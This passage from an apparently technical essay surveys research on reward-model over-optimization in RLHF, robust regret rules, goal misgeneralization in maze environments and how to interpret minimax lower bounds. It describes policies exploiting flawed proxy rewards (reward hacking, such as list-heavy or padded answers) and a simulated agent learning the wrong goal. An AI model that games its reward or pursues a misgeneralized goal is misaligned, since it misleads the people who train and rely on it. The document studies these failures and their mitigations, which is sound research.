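The minimum could also depend on which model's scores happen to be shifted lowest. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between responses, so adding 10 points to all its scores for one prompt changes none of its predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by pulling the scores of each pair of responses toward zero during training. Regret avoids the problem because such shifts don't change it.

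### Errors that every model shares

Ensembles help only if their models make different mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, and those from models trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes.

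No choice of $\beta$ would have prevented this. If all ten models give a response a score of 1, its robust score is 1 for every $\beta$. A robust Bayesian would say the class of priors was too narrow, because it left out people's actual reward function.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a corresponding theorem for averages. As the number of independently trained reward models $n$ grows, a policy trained on their mean score approaches one trained on their shared expected score, and the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose each model overrates a response by 0.5 points on average and has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the shared 0.5-point error remains.

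Training then magnifies any remaining error, because the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ weights responses by $e^{r/\lambda}$. Compared with a correctly scored response, one overrated by 0.5 becomes 2.7 times too likely when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and about 148 times too likely when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

### Robust regret and robust value

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses a single reward model and allows for errors around it. The class contains every distribution over reward functions within a *Wasserstein distance* $\delta$ of the learned one. This distance is how far the scores must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A policy's average reward depends only on each response's average score, so the class reduces to letting the adversary change the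 scores $\hat r_i$ for each prompt by a total of at most $\delta$.

The *robust value* rule maximizes the lowest average reward the adversary can cause. The *robust regret* rule, a close relative of Γ-minimax regret, instead minimizes the largest shortfall from the best policy under the same changed scores. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$, the two rules solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{value:}\quad &\max_\pi\ \sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i\\
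\text{regret:}\quad &\min_\pi\ \delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.
\end{aligned}$$

To reduce value, the adversary lowers the score of the policy's most likely response, so the value rule spreads probability evenly to limit the loss. To increase regret, the adversary can raise the score of a response to which the policy gives little probability. The adversary gains little by raising a response that starts far below the best one, so the regret rule gives such a response little or no probability. With proxy rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the rules produce the following policies.

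| Rule | Response scoring 1 | Response scoring 0.5 | Response scoring 0 | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the proxy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robust regret, δ = 1 | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.875 |
| Robust value, δ = 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Robust regret, δ = 3 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Robust value, δ = 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.5 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the value rule if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, even if its scores are too high or too low. Over-optimization often involves a worse failure, in which the top-scoring response is bad. If the true rewards in the example were 0, 0.5 and 1, the regret rule with $\delta=1$ would earn 0.125, less than the value rule's 0.25.

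Their experiments started from a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The prompts came from a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy was a small reward model that agreed with a larger gold model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. Most of the training used *GRPO*, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. (PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.)

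For robust regret, Wang and colleagues added a bonus to the proxy reward. In a simple version, the bonus went to the sampled response with the highest value of $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$. The full version spread the bonus over several responses and increased $\delta$ as the policy moved away from its starting point. The table gives each method's highest gold reward during training, as an improvement over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

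| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Robust regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO (discourages unfamiliar responses) | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| InfoRM (an information-theoretic reward model) | 0.87 | 2.90 |
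| Robust value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Guarding against the worst value hurt performance here, since robust value finished well behind methods with no protection. Robust regret did better, but its simple version still did worse than ordinary GRPO. The full version's lead therefore depends on the spread-out bonus and the growing $\delta$ as well as on the choice of regret. Both ensembles also did worse than PPO with a single reward model, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so the benefit of an ensemble seems to depend a good deal on the setup.

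The figure of 1.43 probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. Wang and colleagues never trained the policy on the gold reward, but they used the gold model to choose the initial $\delta$ and tune other settings. Stopping training at the peak would also require the gold model.

### When the judge is another model

A gold reward model can also make mistakes. If it overrates long answers just as the proxy does, a policy that learns to ramble will appear to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluation model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so they also evaluated the responses with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. By PaLM 2's evaluations, further training made the responses worse in more cases. PaLM 2 isn't a human evaluator either, and may share some of the other models' biases.

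The reported scores are also averages, which are a poor measure of the rare disasters that motivate worst-case rules. Suppose a cautious rule lowers the score by 0.2 points per response but prevents a 5,000-point loss that would otherwise occur once in 10,000 responses. The rule has a net gain of 0.3 points per response. But a test on 1,000 responses would miss the failure 90 per cent of the time, and the cautious rule would then look worse.

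Each experiment also had only one gold reward function. A minimax rule promises something about the least favorable function in a class, so a fair test would use many gold functions and report the worst result. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula that could make this cheaper. If a policy is optimal for a proxy $r$ under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, its average gold reward $r^*$ is

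$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[r^*e^{r/\lambda}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]},$$

where both averages are over the original policy $\pi_0$. Researchers could therefore score one set of responses with many gold functions and compare the rules without training a new policy each time. In two experiments without a separate gold model, fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in reward. The estimates converge more slowly when $\lambda$ is small, which is when over-optimization is most severe.

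### Minimax regret in mazes

In a simple game, researchers can write down the true reward, so they don't need a gold model. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes to study *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. A simulated mouse earns a point for reaching cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs to that corner does nearly as well as one that looks for cheese.

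Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Always running to the corner lowers the average score by at most $\alpha$ points. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can therefore produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes and would pick those where running to the corner fails. The mouse can see the whole maze, so an ideal policy has no regret in any maze and the minimax value is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that value has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze it might meet later.

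Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. Besides the corner game, they used a dish game, where a dish usually held the cheese, and a key game, where only opening chests earned points but the mouse could learn to hoard keys. Ordinary training on random mazes needed about 10 per cent of the mazes to be revealing in the corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. The minimax regret methods kept a collection of mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those more often. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1 per cent of mazes were revealing. The strongest method, which also edited the mazes and used the best possible score in each, worked in all three games with as few as one revealing maze in 100,000.

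The best possible score is seldom known in real training. When the same method estimated that score from the mouse's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The mouse rarely got a high score by chance in the revealing mazes, so the method underestimated the mouse's regret there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimized the mouse's raw reward. For most training mixtures, the cheese was walled off in about 80 per cent of the mazes the adversary collected, and the mouse failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. Like the users who scored every response 10 points lower, these unsolvable mazes give a low reward whatever the policy does but add nothing to regret.

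Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) apply a similar idea to a learned simulator in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. An adversary looks for policies whose results the simulator predicts badly, and the simulator then learns from new data about those cases. This cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most. They also suggest using the method against reward hacking, but they tested it only on simulators.

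The maze guarantee is harder to apply when the reward function is unknown. It assumes that the training reward is correct even in the rare mazes, and that the mouse can see which maze it is in. A coding assistant can't see which reward function its user has. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to hidden information, but the guarantee weakens by the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest average regret possible in actual use. In the coding example with 20 per cent tidy-up users, that difference is 0.64 points, which is how far following the remark falls short of the best rule.

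## How to state and read a lower bound

A lower bound is a value that no method's loss can fall below. The bound may hold for some reward function, under one prior, or under a whole class of priors, and theorems that differ on this point can look almost identical.

### Four claims of impossibility

In the example of the coding assistant that reads a user's remark, the loss is regret and the class $\Gamma$ consists of tidy-up shares between 10 and 30 per cent. The table gives four ways to complete the sentence "every method has a loss of at least $L$", each true up to a different value of $L$.

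| Every method has a loss of at least $L$ ... | Largest such $L$ | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| on average, under every prior in $\Gamma$ | $\min_{\pi\in\Gamma}\min_\delta r(\pi,\delta)$ | 0.98 |
| on average, under one stated prior $\pi_0$ in $\Gamma$ (here 20%) | $\min_\delta r(\pi_0,\delta)$ | 1.36 |
| on average, under at least one prior in $\Gamma$ | $\max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\min_\delta r(\pi,\delta)$ | 1.74 |
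| under some reward function, which may differ from method to method | $\min_\delta\max_r R(r,\delta)$ | 2 |

Each claim implies the ones below it. If the lower bound holds under every prior in $\Gamma$, it holds under $\pi_0$, and therefore under at least one prior in $\Gamma$. A method whose average loss is at least $L$ under some prior must also lose at least $L$ under some reward function.

The implications don't generally run backward. When $L$ is 2, the last claim is true and the other three are false, since no share between 10 and 30 per cent forces an average loss above 1.74. (The last two claims coincide if $\Gamma$ contains every prior and the minimax theorem applies.)

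Nayebi's communication bounds belong in the last row. The information bound of Marklund and colleagues belongs in the second row, with independent rewards as the stated prior. Moving up the table can greatly reduce the lower bound. In the two-world calculation, it fell from $0.167\gamma$ to between $0.003\gamma$ and $0.036\gamma$.

### Why promises have the opposite order

An assistant that follows the remark has a loss of 2 under both reward functions, so its average loss is 2 under every prior. A worst-case promise therefore also holds for every prior in $\Gamma$, and a promise for every prior in $\Gamma$ also holds for $\pi_0$. In the example, the best promises at these three levels are 2, 1.74 and 1.36, the same as the floors in the table.

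The order reverses because an impossibility result rules out a guarantee. Saying that a runner can't win every race is a weaker claim than saying that the runner can't win any. A worst-case lower bound rules out only the strongest guarantee, that a single method will do well whatever people want. It is therefore the weakest kind of impossibility result, and readers used to worst-case guarantees can easily overrate it.

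### Average loss and the chance of a catastrophe

Suppose one assistant loses 1 point on every request, and another loses 10,000 points on one request in 10,000 and nothing on the rest. Both have an average loss of 1, so a lower bound on average loss does not distinguish them. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* therefore proposes a finer measure, the *quantile*. A method's quantile at level $p$ is the smallest threshold that its loss exceeds with probability at most $p$. The first assistant's quantile is 1 for any $p$ below 1, while the second's is 0 when $p$ is 1 per cent and 10,000 when $p$ is one in 100,000.

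The *minimax quantile*, as *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) defines it, is

$$\min_\delta\max_r\;\inf\{t:\Pr\nolimits_{r,\delta}(\text{loss}>t)\le p\}.$$

The minimax quantile is the smallest loss threshold that a method can guarantee with confidence $1-p$ for every reward function. A lower bound on it concerns the chance of a large loss.

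A bound on the average gives only limited information about that chance. If no loss can exceed $S$ and the average is at least $A$, a loss of $t$ or more has a probability of at least

$$\frac{A-t}{S-t}\quad\text{for } t<A.$$

For thresholds above $A$ there is no such guarantee, because the method might lose exactly $A$ every time. Proving that catastrophes are unavoidable therefore requires bounding their probability directly. Many proofs show only that the failure probability is at least some fixed fraction, such as one in eight. *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (2026) uses the term *strong* only for impossibility results in which the lower bound on that probability approaches one.

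### Hard cases that change with the sample size

Suppose a company wants to know whether users approve more often when its assistant patches or asks first. The company tries each behavior on half of $T$ users and adopts the one with more approvals. If both approval rates are near 50 per cent, the observed difference has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt T$. The table gives the average loss, in percentage points of approval, for three ways of setting the true difference.

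| Users | Difference always 10 points | Difference uniform from −20 to 20 points | Worst difference for this many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 1,600 | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

If the difference stays at 10 points, the loss falls exponentially. In the last column, an adversary picks a new difference for each sample size: 7.5 points for 100 users, 3.8 for 400 and 1.9 for 1,600. The loss then falls only as $1/\sqrt T$, because the adversary keeps the difference too small to detect reliably.

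The middle column falls as $1/T$ because only differences of about $1/\sqrt T$ or less still cause mistakes, and both the chance of such a difference and the loss when one occurs shrink as $1/\sqrt T$. *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this rate is the best possible for any number of options if the prior is smooth and does not depend on $T$. The prior in a minimax proof usually depends on $T$, just as the Beta prior for a proportion narrowed as the survey grew.

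Which column matters depends on the question. A company collecting more and more data on one product faces a fixed difference, even if it doesn't know how large it is. The last column is more relevant to a company that must choose a sample size before learning anything about the difference. The best method also depends on which column matters. *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (2022) proves that the algorithm with the lowest average loss under a prior does not achieve the exponential decrease in fixed cases.

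### Learning a follower's reward

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who must learn what a follower wants. For example, rangers choose a patrol plan and a poacher responds to it. The rangers try plans for $K$ rounds, observe the responses and then choose a final plan. Their loss is how far this plan falls short of the best one, given how the poacher responds to each. The poacher chooses more rewarding actions more often, and a parameter $\eta$ measures how reliably the poacher does this.

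In the hard cases, the leader has $d$ actions and the follower has two. The leader earns $R_{\max}$ whenever the follower picks the second. One of the leader's actions makes that response slightly more attractive to the follower, by $\frac{1}{2\eta}\sqrt{d/K}$, and the others leave the follower indifferent. The leader doesn't know which action is the effective one. Bergerault and colleagues prove that for $d\ge 32$ and $K\ge 4d$, every method has an average loss of at least

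$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac dK}$$

in at least one of the $d$ cases. For 100 actions, the cases and the bound change with the number of rounds as follows.

| Rounds | Chance of the desired response to the effective action | Lower bound, as a share of $R_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56.2% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.2% | 0.23% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1% | 0.023% |

All other actions have a 50 per cent chance of success, so the $d$ cases become more alike as the data grow. If the leader divides the rounds equally, the effective action's advantage is about a quarter of a standard deviation of its observed success rate, however many rounds there are. If the effective action's chance instead stayed at 56.2 per cent, its advantage after a million rounds would be about 12 standard deviations, and the leader would almost certainly find it. The theorem therefore limits how fast a leader can learn across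 all such games, but it doesn't show that learning fails in any one of them. After about 520 rounds, it no longer rules out an average loss of 1 per cent of $R_{\max}$.

The theorem is a worst-case claim, but its proof also gives an average-case one. The proof starts from an imaginary game in which no action is effective. In that game, at most a quarter of the actions can get more than four times an equal share of the leader's attention, and at most a quarter can have more than an $8/d$ chance of dominating the final plan. At least half of the actions therefore exceed neither limit. If one of these is the effective action, the data are so similar to the imaginary game's that the leader misses it at least half the time.

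Since the bound holds in at least half of the cases, the average loss under equal weights is at least half the printed bound. Under unequal weights, the average loss is at least the printed bound times the total weight of the less likely half of the cases. If the leader gives one action a 90 per cent chance of being effective and splits the rest equally among the other 99, that weight is about 5 per cent, so the minimum average loss is about a tenth of its value under equal weights.

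Another result in the same paper uses hard cases that don't change with $K$. If the leader only observes the response to one fixed plan, two follower reward functions can produce identical data but require opposite plans. When $\eta$ is 1 and the leader's reward is 0 or 1, any plan's losses in the two resulting games add up to at least 0.23. With even odds on the two games, the average loss is therefore at least 0.115 after any number of rounds. The leader can remove this problem by trying other plans.

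Bergerault and colleagues also give an algorithm that chooses informative plans. Apart from logarithmic factors, its loss falls as $1/\sqrt K$ after a warm-up phase, so the lower bound has the right dependence on the number of rounds. But the algorithm's guarantee grows in proportion to $d$ and the lower bound only to $\sqrt d$, which leaves a factor of 10 unexplained for 100 actions. (A remark in the paper gives $\sqrt d$ for the algorithm's average loss, but the theorem behind it has $d$.)

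### Learning from scored responses

In the second example, part of the lower bound does not shrink as the data grow. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives $N$ noisy scores for responses to various prompts and must then choose a response to each prompt. The learner has a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate reward functions, which may not include the true one, and the best candidate has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$. A coverage number $C$ measures how rare some responses are in the data. When $C$ is 10, for example, the rarer of two responses appears only a tenth of the time.

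Their bound is *agnostic*, meaning that it doesn't assume the true function belongs to $\mathcal F$. For every learner, some true reward function gives an average regret of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt C}{48}\left(\sqrt\varepsilon+R_{\max}\sqrt{b/N}\right),$$

where $b$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates in $\mathcal F$.

The second term vanishes as $N$ grows, but the first does not depend on $N$. With scores between 0 and 1, $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the first term is 0.002, and the constants inside the proof improve this to 0.018. It does not necessarily follow that a slightly wrong class of reward functions causes a permanent loss.

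The hard cases show why that would be a mistake. Half of all requests come from a group of prompts with two possible responses each. Every candidate in $\mathcal F$ rates the two equally, but one is actually better by 0.14 points, and one prompt gives no information about which response is better for another. For scores between 0 and 1, there are about $43N\varepsilon$ of these prompts, so their number grows with the data.

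| Scores collected | Prompts in the group | Scores per prompt for the rarer response | Average regret from these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 430 | 1.2 | At least 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 43,000 | 1.2 | At least 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 430 (kept fixed) | 116 | Below 0.0001 for a learner that follows the majority |

The learner gets at most about one useful score per prompt unless the set of prompts stays fixed. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as "a finite-sample minimax statement rather than an asymptotic impossibility result".

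The growing cases can still be realistic. Chatbot users keep writing new prompts, so a company with more data usually has more distinct prompts too. The doubtful assumption is that each prompt's better response is unrelated to the others'. The proof gives the two possibilities even odds, independently for every prompt. If a single preference determined the better response to every prompt, the learner could pool its scores across prompts and find the answer quickly.

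The same proof shows that if the rarer response is better with probability $w$, for $w$ up to one half, the lower bound from these prompts is $0.035w$. This is 0.018 at even odds, 0.007 when $w$ is 20 per cent and 0.002 when $w$ is 5 per cent. If a designer's class $\Gamma$ has $w$ ranging from 5 to 20 per cent, the bound of 0.002 holds under every prior in $\Gamma$, and the bound of 0.007 holds under at least one.

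Lee and colleagues also state the bound as a probability: for some reward function, the learner has at least a one in eight chance of a regret of half the printed amount or more. The chance is over the training data, since their regret already averages over prompts. With 10,000 scores and 1,024 candidate functions, no policy can have a regret above about 0.08 in any of the hard cases, so this isn't a bound on catastrophes. For each hard case, there is also some learner that does well. In one, the more common response is better for every prompt, so a learner that always picks it has no regret.

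At least two assumptions would remove these hard cases. The first is that the class's error is the same for every response to a given prompt, as when raters are generous about some topics. Under this assumption, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound with no $\varepsilon$ term for a method that learns from score differences within each prompt. The second is a limit on the largest error instead of the average one. In the example, the best candidate's typical error is only 0.03, but it misjudges the rarer response by 0.14 on every prompt in the group. A designer who could show that no error exceeds 0.1 would therefore rule out all of these cases.

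### Finding the assumption that removes a bound

*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) is a good example of this kind of reading. Simon Du and colleagues had proved that a learner may need exponentially many trials even if it has *features*, numerical descriptions of the actions, that can predict every reward to within a small error $\epsilon$. In their hard case, one action among a huge number has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. One can construct features this accurate without knowing which action has reward 1, and such features don't help the learner find it.

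The construction requires many features, about 11,000 for a million actions and an error of 0.1. Van Roy and Dong prove that learning is fast when the features are few and accurate enough. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, a learner choosing among a million actions can find one within 0.25 of the best in fewer than 2,800 trials. Such a small set of features can be that accurate only if it contains information about which action gives a reward.

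Both theorems are correct, and they apply to different combinations of accuracy and number of features. Someone who knew only the first might have given up on learning from approximate features, but a designer who also knows the second can check which theorem applies to a given set of features.

### A checklist for authors

Authors of lower bounds could make this reading much easier by including four things.

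1. Name the hard cases, and say whether they change with the sample size.
2. Give the prior that the proof puts on them.
3. Report the bound as the weights of that prior vary.
4. Say what class of reward functions or priors would remove the bound.

The third item is often cheap. In both of the recent bounds above, it takes one extra line of calculation.

A critic could object that the checklist encourages arbitrary priors. A worst-case theorem holds under any prior, but an author who reports averages can choose weights that make a bound look alarming or harmless. For example, a company that dislikes a result could put 99 per cent of the weight on the easiest case and declare the problem solved.

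The proof already contains a choice of cases and usually of weights, so reporting them adds no new assumption and leaves the worst-case theorem unchanged. An author can also report the bound for a range of weights instead of picking one. In the example with scored responses, a company that wants to replace the floor of 0.018 with 0.002 has to defend the claim that the rarer response is better for only 5 per cent of the prompts. Critics can test that claim by asking users to compare the two responses on a sample of prompts.

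The objection is partly right, because weights on the hard cases describe only what happens if one of those cases is true. A reader also needs the probability $q$ that one of them is. Since regret is never negative, the average regret is at least $q$ times the bound, but $q$ may be small or unknown. Under a continuous prior, $q$ is zero for any finite list of cases, so the author would have to extend the proof to reward functions close to the ones on the list. If nobody can defend a value for $q$, the author should report the bound as conditional on the hard cases.
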